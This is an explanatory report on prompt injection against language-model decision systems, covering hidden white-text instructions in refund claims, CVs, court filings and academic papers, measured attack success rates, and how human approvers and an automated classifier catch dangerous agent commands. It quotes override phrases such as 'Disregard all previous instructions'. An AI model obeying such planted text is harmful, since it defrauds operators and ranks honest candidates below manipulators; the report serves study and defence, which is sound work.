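# Human Review of Automated Language-Model Decisions on Untrusted Input

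## What is an automated decision on untrusted input, and where can a person step in?

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting, one fragment at a time, how it is likely to continue. Organisations use them to process documents in bulk, such as job applications, refund claims, court filings and invoices. Sometimes an employee reads the model's answer and then decides. An automated decision is an outcome that takes effect on the model's output without a person deciding first, as when an application falls below a cut-off score or money leaves an account.

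The documents usually come from someone with a stake in the result. Untrusted input is text or files from a person whose interests may conflict with those of the organisation running the model. The term covers honest senders too, because the organisation cannot tell them from dishonest ones in advance. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) observes that CV screening reverses the usual relation between assessor and material, because the candidate supplies the document that determines the outcome.

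An obvious safeguard is to have a person make or approve the decision before it takes effect, which engineers call a human-in-the-loop design. How much this helps depends on what can go wrong between the document's arrival and the payment.

### From a claim to a payment

A hypothetical furniture retailer uses a model to handle refund claims. A customer fills in a form with an order number and an explanation, and may attach a file, such as a repairer's report. Ordinary software fetches the item, price and delivery date from the retailer's own database and extracts the text from the attachment. It then builds the prompt, the single stretch of text that the model receives. The prompt begins with the retailer's instructions, which tell the model to approve a refund if the goods arrived damaged and the customer reported it within thirty days, and to answer APPROVE or REFUSE with an amount and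 a one-line reason. The order record comes next, followed by the text the customer submitted.

Software picks out the verdict and the amount from the model's answer, checks that the amount does not exceed what the customer paid, and orders the payment. The check on the amount is a fixed limit, a restriction that ordinary code enforces outside the model and that the model's output cannot change.

In an honest claim, a customer reports that an £80 lamp arrived two days ago with a cracked base. The order record confirms the delivery date. The model returns APPROVE, £80, "damaged on arrival, reported in time", and she has her money within minutes, without anyone at the retailer seeing the claim.

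Real prompts look much the same. Barach prints one for CV screening. The operator instructs the model to score the candidate from 0 to 100 on demonstrated skills, and a block with the candidate's name, job title and skills follows. Markers separate the two parts, but they are also text in the same prompt.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is content in the input, often hidden, that makes a model depart from the task its operator set. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published an influential account of it in December 2025, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It gives the example of a recruiter whose system tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and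 approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

Many security engineers think they have seen this problem before, in SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a careless web page pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the database runs any fragment of SQL the text contains. Parameterised queries fix this. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. By then the database has settled what the query does, so it treats any SQL in the value as text to search for, not as a command.

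The cure works because a database treats operations and values as different things. A language model doesn't separate them. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. The retailer's refund rule and the customer's complaint both reach the model as tokens, and both affect how likely it is to answer APPROVE. The complaint has to affect the answer, because otherwise there would be no reason to have the model read it.

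Developers try to separate the operator's instructions from outside material. They scan the input for suspicious phrases, train models to give the operator's text priority, and label outside material. David C describes these methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not make it. He accepts that labels can make an attack harder, but he distrusts lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always reword the attack.

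Chat systems tag each passage with a role, such as user message, web search result or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activity, to tell which tag a passage carried. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the trace that the tag leaves. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. It scored passages in the style of the model's reasoning as reasoning at 85% on average. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation retagged as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion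 about who was speaking to 70% where it showed the most.

Barach's results do not show that fencing off a candidate's text as inert data would protect a real model. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, every injected CV succeeded against an unprotected pipeline, and none succeeded once the text was fenced off. But the screening model was simulated by a program that looks for commands only outside the fence, so the fence could not fail. Measurements by Ye and colleagues give good reason to doubt that real models reliably ignore commands inside a fence.

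David C proposes a different comparison, to a "confused deputy", which is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. The refund system fits this description because it can order payments from the retailer's account, which no customer can do, and it receives text from customers. Engineers can normally repair a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because no repair removes the risk. He concludes that organisations can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a suitable use for a language model.

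He bases this conclusion on how the models work but offers no proof, and he says only that the problem "may never" go away entirely. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports the same admission from OpenAI, a leading developer. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that ranks software security risks, calling it an "unresolved problem".

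Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 on attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. The rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, it was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The NCSC's argument still holds, but in a weaker form. A planted instruction will usually fail against a strong model, but an outsider who can submit a second claim under another name can try again. The figures also cover only attempts to get past a model's instructions, and there are other ways to influence its decision.

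### Planted orders and planted facts

Instruction injection is prompt injection that gives the model an order, such as "approve this CV". Data injection plants false or hidden content for the model to weigh, such as an invisible list of skills, without giving an order. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report hidden manipulation in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real CVs and give examples of both types. One hidden line begins "Disregard all previous instructions". Other CVs hide lists of software tools, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement.

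Data injection would work even if the model perfectly separated instructions from data. The model assesses skills planted in a CV along with the rest of its contents, as the operator intends, but those skills may be false and no human reader sees them.

Hidden skills may also suit screening software better than a hidden instruction such as "Hire Me". The software typically sorts a CV into fields such as skills, experience and education, and often matches keywords against the job first, so a hidden skill fits into a field where "Hire Me" would not. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they did not test whether either kind of injection changed an outcome. The practice of hiding skills predates language models. Their CVs from 2019 already contain hidden skills and job-related text, which at that time could only have fooled keyword searches and older matching software.

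Barach treats a visible false statement as a question of truthfulness, not prompt injection. Customers falsely reported broken lamps long before this software existed, and a human reader can at least see the statement and question it.

Suppose a customer submits a manipulated claim to the furniture retailer. He bought a sofa for £900 seven months ago and has used it happily since. He attaches a repairer's report whose visible text mentions a loose leg. Below it, white type on the white page states that the thirty-day limit does not apply to this order and instructs the claims system to approve a full refund. The software that extracts the text ignores colour, so the hidden instruction ends up in the prompt with the rest. If the model follows this instruction, it outputs APPROVE, £900, with a plausible reason, and the software pays. The fixed limit does not prevent this, because £900 is what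 he paid.

He could instead have planted a false fact. Suppose the white text reads like a service log entry: "Customer telephoned two days after delivery to report a broken frame." A filter that looks for instructions would find none, and a model that applied the retailer's rule correctly would approve the claim.

### Systems that decide and systems that act

The retailer's model only gives a verdict, and fixed code makes the payment. In other systems, the model chooses the actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which such an agent works. The model receives instructions from the developer and the user, then writes a tool call, which names a function and the values to put in it, for instance "issue refund, order 4471, £900". Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the same running text, and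 the model writes the next call. Tool results, including emails and web pages, sit beside the trusted instructions with no separation of privilege, so an outsider's text can arrive halfway through a task and steer later steps.

A manipulated agent can do more damage than a manipulated scorer. In the worst case, according to David C, an attacker could do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns, cancel orders and schedule installations. If it is built carelessly, a customer could get it to return someone else's order. The paper suggests requiring the customer's credentials when the chatbot acts, or blocking the model from other customers' data for the whole session. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening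 ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the company's browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it gets more done.

A system that only scores its input is not necessarily safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also design a CV screener in which a separate, isolated copy of the model scores each CV, so a poisoned CV cannot sabotage a rival's. It can still raise its own score. They accept this, remarking that a particularly good-looking CV would do the same. An employer who wants an honest ranking has more reason to worry, because the ranking is the system's only output and the attacker wants a place on the shortlist.

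The same goes for courts. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes lawyers in Brazil who instructed the court's AI system to contest their petition only superficially. A claimant in Connecticut hid white text telling any AI reviewer to agree with him. The lawyers and the claimant sought only a favourable reading. The Brazilian system caught the command, and the Connecticut court said it used no AI to review filings.

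### Where a person can stand

A person can approve every decision before it takes effect, decide only the cases that the system refers, audit a sample afterwards, or hear appeals. Only approval and referral can prevent harm, because they happen before a decision takes effect, while audits and appeals can at best undo it.

When a clerk must approve every case, the model only drafts decisions, so strictly speaking none are automated. The clerk can stop any bad payment, including the one for the sofa, if she notices the problem. She can't do that if her screen shows only "damaged on arrival, approve £900". If she opens the report and the order record, she can see a loose leg and a delivery date seven months earlier, but still not the white sentence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that every agent ask for confirmation of sensitive actions as far as possible. They also warn that tired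 or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and that an attack can be disguised as an innocuous command. Approving every case also makes every customer wait for a clerk, including the owner of the broken lamp.

A routing rule settles which cases go to a person and which the system decides alone, so most claims can still be handled quickly. The retailer might refer every claim above £500 and every attachment whose extracted text differs from the page as a reader sees it. The lamp refund would still go out in minutes, while the sofa claim would wait for a person. The rule could also use the risk score from Barach's software, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with hidden text, odd characters and phrases that address the evaluator. The software labels a document suspicious from 0.30 and malicious from 0.70, and the operator can hold such documents for a person.

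Referral protects only in the cases its rule covers. A £90 claim with a false statement in ordinary visible type meets neither of the retailer's conditions, so nobody reviews it. A rule that relies on the model's own judgement, such as "refer the cases you are unsure of", is even weaker, because text that influences the verdict can also influence whether the model refers the case.

An audit happens after the money has gone. If auditors draw a fraction *p* of paid claims at random and fraudsters have put through *n* manipulated ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% sample, a single manipulated sofa claim has a 5% chance of being drawn. With twenty such claims, the chance that at least one is drawn is about 64%, and the auditor must still recognise it. Audits are therefore poor at catching any particular fraud but fairly good at exposing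 a repeated one. The retailer can then change its rules and try to recover the money, though it cannot undo the leak of a customer record. It can also use a random sample to estimate how often unattended decisions go wrong. Complaints and referred cases cannot provide that estimate because they are not typical of the rest.

Appeals depend on somebody complaining, so they can correct mistakes made against the outsider but rarely catch manipulation in the outsider's favour. Had the model wrongly refused the lamp claim, the customer would have known and written in, and a person could have corrected the decision. The sofa's owner got his £900, so he will not appeal. In hiring, the injured party is the candidate who was ranked lower, and she has no way of knowing that hidden text lifted somebody else above her.

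## How often do outsiders manipulate these decisions, and does it work?

Complaints rarely reveal manipulation, so measuring how often it occurs requires searching every document in a large set of real submissions, regardless of the decision. Zhang and colleagues did this with CVs.

### What 196,682 CVs contained

The CVs came from hireEZ, which sells recruiting software. The matching set holds 83,277 CVs that passed through its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The tracking set holds 113,405 CVs from the systems where employers store applications, and goes back to July 2019. A detector looked for text that software could extract but a person could not see, and a language model then judged whether somebody had hidden it on purpose. Together they flagged 993 CVs in the matching set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the tracking set (0.91%).

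Very few of these CVs tried to give the model orders. Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged CVs in the matching set and 95.7% in the tracking set. By those shares, about 140 of the 196,682 CVs contained an instruction, or roughly one in 1,400. The instructions were crude. Zhang and colleagues found none of the attack strings that academic researchers have built, which a computer optimises against a particular model and which look like gibberish to a person. Applicants who gave orders wrote them in ordinary sentences, and about 60% of them combined several well-known tricks.

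The share of CVs with hidden injections peaked and then fell in the paper's data, although its abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the tracking set, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching set, it fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0%. The researchers guess that publicity about prompt injection led applicants to try it, and that fear of detection then deterred some of them. The number of manipulated CVs in the matching product still grew, because applications grew faster than the rate fell.

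By late 2025 the rate in the tracking set was back to its level from before employers commonly used language models for screening. Much of what the detector found is probably the old habit of stuffing CVs with keywords. Instructions to the model were more than twice as common among flagged CVs in the newer matching set as in the tracking set. They might be spreading, but the two sets also come from different sources, which could explain the difference.

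Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which is a little too confident. When they checked flagged CVs by hand, they estimated that 86% of the detector's flags were correct. If that holds throughout, the confirmed rate is nearer 0.9%. They also inspected 100 CVs that the detectors had passed as clean and found no hidden text, but even if 3% of the "clean" CVs were manipulated, a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty. The true rate could be slightly under 1% or several times higher.

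The study also left out visible lies, which are presumably much more common, and all its data came through one company. Most importantly, its 1% is only a rate of attempts, since the CVs carried no record of who got an interview. The researchers chose not to test injections on live screening systems because they did not want to harm real applicants.

### What one sentence does to a ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested the effect by asking a model to rank ten invented CVs, all written to one template, for a real IT support specialist advertisement. They then added a single sentence to one CV and compared the rankings over 100 rounds, with the CVs in shuffled order. The sentence gave the candidate no new qualification. One version praised the candidate ("This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate."),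 and the other told the model to rank the candidate above all the rest, whatever the CV contained.

When all ten candidates had five years of experience, either sentence raised the CV about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and improved the CV's position in about 86% of rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the praise raised the CV only 0.6 of a place on average, while the instruction raised it 2.4 places and improved its position in 60% of rounds.

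A gain of four places is close to the maximum. Ten equal candidates hold an average position of 5.5, so a lone manipulator who always came first would gain 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the manipulator up 4.2 places for the praise and 4.1 for the order.

Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to more and more of the ten CVs, and its benefit fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain and the success rate both approached zero once about 80% of candidates used it. The researchers describe this as competition, because the sentence no longer sets a candidate apart when everyone uses it.

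The gain collapses because there are only ten places to share out. It would shrink in the same way with a model that obeyed every order, so the collapse does not mean that the model became harder to fool. If *k* of ten candidates inject and the model ranks all of them above the honest ones, the injectors' average position is (*k* + 1)/2 and their average gain is 5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2, or (10 − *k*)/2. That is 4.5 places for one injector, one place for eight and nothing for ten. With eight injectors, the two honest candidates would drop to ninth and tenth, so widespread manipulation penalizes honest candidates even as it removes the reward for cheating.

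Real pools are far from that point. At a rate of 1%, a pool of ten CVs contains at least one injection about one time in ten, and two or more only about one time in 230. A manipulator is therefore usually the only one in the pool, which is when manipulation helps most.

In another experiment, five of the ten candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years, the minimum for the job. The stronger candidates should fill the top half, so a weaker one had to overtake them to gain much. With the praise, weaker candidates gained 3.0 places on average under DeepSeek-V3.2 and none under GPT-4o-mini. With the order, they gained 6.5 places under DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 under GPT-4o-mini.

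The paper's summary describes weaker candidates as "occasionally" overtaking stronger ones, which understates the effect on DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. The five weaker candidates cannot have an average starting position worse than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the manipulator first or second on average, ahead of nearly all the candidates with twice the experience.

These figures come from one job advertisement, one CV template and one measure of quality, years of experience. Real candidates differ in more ways, which could give a planted sentence a smaller or larger effect. Both models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Baxi and colleagues present the results as evidence about when rankings are vulnerable, and warn against reading them as general effect sizes.

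### Which hidden text works

Baxi and colleagues tested praise and orders, but most real applicants who hide text add skills. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared several kinds of hidden text on the same task. They drew 150 pairs of job and applicant from LinkedIn data and had the model label each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They counted an attack as successful if the label moved up. The hidden text could be an order, a list of keywords from the advertisement, an invented job history, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. They tried each kind at four positions in the applicant's profile.

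Mu and colleagues tested twelve configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model as its own configuration. The table gives the range of attack success rates they measured without any added defence. It lists GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini at minimal reasoning separately because they were so easily manipulated.

| Hidden text | Ten other configurations | GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
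| Keywords from the advertisement | 6.6–22.5% | 82.4–93.7% |
| An order to the model | 8.1–39.0% | 82.6–92.3% |
| Invented job history | 16.6–46.2% | 97.1–99.6% |
| False notice of easier requirements | 33.0–97.5% | 95.9–99.5% |

Keywords, the method real applicants favour, were generally the weakest, and false notices were the strongest in nine of the twelve configurations. Applicants may not know this, or they may be aiming at the keyword filters that run before the model, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. Mu and colleagues gave the text straight to the model, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

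Some of the lower rates may be noise, because the measure counts every upward move and a model at its default settings can label the same CV differently on different runs. The rates for false notices are much too high for noise to explain.

The reasoning setting affected the attacks' success rate more than most choices of model did. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time at minimal reasoning and about 20% at high reasoning. Minimal reasoning is cheaper, so an employer who screens thousands of CVs has a reason to choose it.

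A raised label may be correct, because a strong candidate may have deserved it without the attack. To check, Mu and colleagues had three people with hiring experience in software label 61 of the pairs. All three judged 19 of the candidates unsuitable. The models rejected 94.7% of these candidates without an attack. Under attack, they promoted 42.2%, averaged over all methods, positions and models. The sample is small, but these were the clearest rejections in the set.

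Combining the two lines of evidence gives a rough estimate for a single employer. Out of 1,000 applicants, about ten will have hidden text in their CVs, and about nine of those will have planted facts without an instruction to the model. If all nine used keyword lists, at most two would gain a grade on most of the configurations tested, but seven or eight would on GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini at minimal reasoning. The estimate ignores keyword filters and assumes that applicants' lists work as well as the researchers' did. Still, the number of successful manipulations seems to depend at least as much on the employer's choice of model as on how many applicants try.

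Neither experiment covered the strongest models of late 2026, which resist planted orders much better but may be no better at spotting planted facts.

### Two attempts on courts

Employers rarely publish what applicants hide from them, whereas courts publish their rulings. In 2026 two courts punished people for hiding instructions in filings.

On 12 May a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, ruled on the petition whose hidden text told an AI reader to contest it only superficially. The petition was an ordinary employment claim over severance pay and overtime, worth R$842,500, according to OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso. Galileu, an AI system used by Brazilian labour courts, flagged the hidden passage and stopped it before the model processed it, according to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of the amount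 in dispute, about US$16,000, and referred them to the bar.

The lawyers may have been targeting opposing counsel as well as the judge. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* mentions opposing counsel as another possible user of AI on the petition, and the instruction to "contest" would make more sense for software drafting the employer's defence than for a judge's assistant. OAB-MT reports that the employer never answered the claim, but the lawyers could not have known that when they filed it.

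Matthew Elliott was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer when he filed a motion for default on 24 July. Mondaq reports that the motion contained instructions in 4-point white type at the top and bottom. Judge Walter Spader was reading the filings on paper, and *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that he noticed unusual white space. He ordered Elliott to explain himself, and Elliott's next filings contained more hidden messages. On 6 August Spader barred him from filing electronically and required him to file on paper and in person.

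Spader punished the attempt even though no AI was reading the filings. He also observed that a framework designed to catch unreliable output does not cover people who manipulate the input. Connecticut had adopted a rule aimed at unreliable output in June, which requires filers to check what their AI tools produce.

Both attempts failed, but they are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. The public learned of these two because somebody caught them, and a petition whose hidden text had worked would have looked like any other successful petition. Spader's discovery also depended on his reading habits and on where Elliott put the text, since instructions in a file's metadata leave no gap on a printed page.

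In a technical note, CIJMG (2026), a body of the Brazilian judiciary, calls the judge's own conduct the most effective barrier against hidden prompts. The two cases give that claim mixed support, since an attentive judge found the text in Connecticut but software found it in Parauapebas.

### Hidden prompts in academic papers

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Reviewers are supposed to judge for themselves, but some paste the paper into a chatbot. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT appeared. Although a person formally makes the decision, text that an author hides in the paper can influence the decision through the reviewer's chatbot.

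In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post work before publication. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. The instructions in ten papers were for the model to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three contained a whole outline, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

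Some authors admitted that this was inappropriate, while others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defence because a harmless instruction would be enough to expose a chatbot, and every prompt he found was a request for praise.

The true number is certainly higher than the eighteen Lin found. An author can hide a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly, and outsiders cannot access conference submission systems. Lin therefore found only prompts that authors forgot to remove or did not care about removing.

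The prompts he found may not have had much effect. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) took two papers that a leading AI conference had rejected and asked GPT-4o to review each one five times, with and without one of the real hidden prompts. The average rating for one paper went from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other stayed at 8. The model still listed weaknesses, even though the prompt forbade it. With so few runs, the test could have missed a small effect. The ratings also had little room to rise, because the model was already giving about 8 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had turned down.

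Collu and colleagues wrote their prompts with more care and tested them on 26 rejected papers with ChatGPT, then on Gemini and Claude models. The prompts generally worked, including when the attacker did not know which model the reviewer would use. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in his own test, hidden prompts had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for a negative review, so whoever writes the reviewing prompt apparently has some control over the outcome.

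Authors can also raise their scores without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. Detectors of hidden text would not catch this, and conferences could not forbid authors to write better. The same presumably applies to job applicants who have a model polish their CVs.

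Conferences and publishers have not agreed on a response. Collu and colleagues report that NeurIPS and CVPR, two of the largest AI conferences, barred reviewers in 2025 from putting submissions into language models, while ICLR brought models into its reviewing. Elsevier prohibits AI in peer review, and Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. Lin doubts that anyone can enforce a ban and prefers the approach of AAAI, another AI conference. Starting with its 2026 meeting, AAAI gives every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones. Senior members of the programme committee see the AI review first. It contains no score for a hidden prompt to inflate, though a prompt could still slant its text.

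### Why so few incidents are on record

OWASP publishes the security field's best-known list of AI risks, the top 10 for language-model applications. The 2026 edition, published on 4 August, ranks prompt injection first, as earlier editions did. It was also the first edition to check the experts' ranking against a large set of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top 10 on the incident data alone.

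According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to the incidents. Prompt injection kept first place because of the vote.

OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a "defense effect": security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean successes reach a public database. This is plausible, and the improved resistance of the best models fits it. But a low count would look the same if attackers seldom tried, or if they often succeeded and nobody noticed. The number recorded is roughly

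recorded incidents = *N* × *s* × *d* × *r*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* the share that succeed, *d* the share of successes that somebody notices, and *r* the share of those that somebody reports. OWASP's explanation is that *s* is small. The count alone cannot separate that from a small *d* or a small *r*.

For automated decisions, *d* is probably very small. A leaked customer database tends to come to light because the data turn up somewhere or a customer complains, but a CV that manipulation has moved from fourth place to first just looks like a good CV. If 1,000 manipulated applications succeeded in a year, and employers noticed 1% of them and reported a tenth of those, only one incident would be recorded. Even that one might not count, because vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in software products, not dishonest applicants. Probably none of the 2,030 CVs in the hireEZ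 data would have qualified.

The record is also skewed towards clumsy attempts, because people notice white text that leaves a gap on the page or a command in capital letters, but miss a careful false entry in a list of skills. Anyone who judged by the known cases would underestimate both how many attempts there are and how well they work.

Misinformation, OWASP's term for wrong or misleading model output that somebody relies on, shows the reverse pattern. Invicti reports that practitioners voted it near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. One likely reason is that nobody is trying to hide these errors, and they often come to light when somebody acts on the answer and it fails.

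Prompt injection's first place on OWASP's list doesn't measure how often it happens either. ReversingLabs quotes Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP tool, as saying that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about. The list also covers every kind of application, including coding assistants and agents with access to company systems, where one successful injection can do far more damage than moving a CV up a ranking. An employer or an insurer cannot use the list to tell how many of its own decisions somebody has manipulated.

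An organisation that keeps its inputs can measure how often hidden text planted by real people changes its decisions, which Zhang and colleagues could not do. It can search its archive for hidden text, remove that text, run the same model on the cleaned documents and count how many decisions change. Repeated runs on the original documents would show how much the answers vary anyway. The test would miss false statements in visible text.

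## How well do people catch bad decisions when asked to approve them?

The protection a human approver adds depends on the catch rate, which is the share of bad decisions the approver stops out of those they review. If the furniture retailer's clerk stops nine manipulated claims in ten, the retailer has nearly solved its problem, but if she stops only one in ten, it pays for her time and still loses most of the money.

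To measure how often people catch bad decisions, researchers need to know which ones are bad, so they usually plant them. Much of the newest evidence comes from programming, where agents ask their users for permission many times a day. Experiments in hiring, lending and medicine are closer to a case reviewer's work, but most measure how much people follow advice.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

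In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic tested how carefully people give that permission and published the results in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

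The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
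|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers were a poor backup for the automated check. They stopped about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

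The human catch rate also fell within a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The flat rate suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. But Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. It also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent programmer Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click OK every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions.

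With 1,053 testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A bigger doubt is whether people with something to lose would behave the same way, since the testers had no code of their own at risk. They were also developers in the middle of another job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise at the same time, whereas a claims clerk only has to review. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was plainly dangerous, while a manipulated claim usually looks ordinary. The 13.6% is therefore good evidence about permission prompts that interrupt other work and much weaker evidence about clerks.

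In Anthropic's figures from real use, the same users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude Code presents before it starts a task.

Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught a mistake. Still, the 39% rejection rate for plans shows that these users do object when a request concerns something they have an opinion about. Plans also come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted.

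Other evidence suggests that habit explains some of the 97%. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because some tools use past approvals to decide what to permit in future. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

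### Errors that look like good work

People might do better with more time and finished work to examine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent on six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect, an error that those tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

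Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect, so an employer could not have used these ratings to find the bad approvals.

In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests. The problem was usually that they checked the wrong thing. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

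Participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, and understood what that evidence meant in 30. The largest drop came at the start, when they chose what to look at. A refund clerk can fail in the same way if she carefully checks the order number, the customer's name and the amount, which are all genuine, when the false statement is about the date the customer reported the damage.

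The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. The study is stronger evidence that a reviewer can be active and confident but still wrong.

Neither of these experiments involved an outsider trying to mislead anyone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Dark patterns are web page designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The researchers put 16 of them into test websites and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. When overseeing, they watched a recording of Operator at work and could pause it, let it run to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement.

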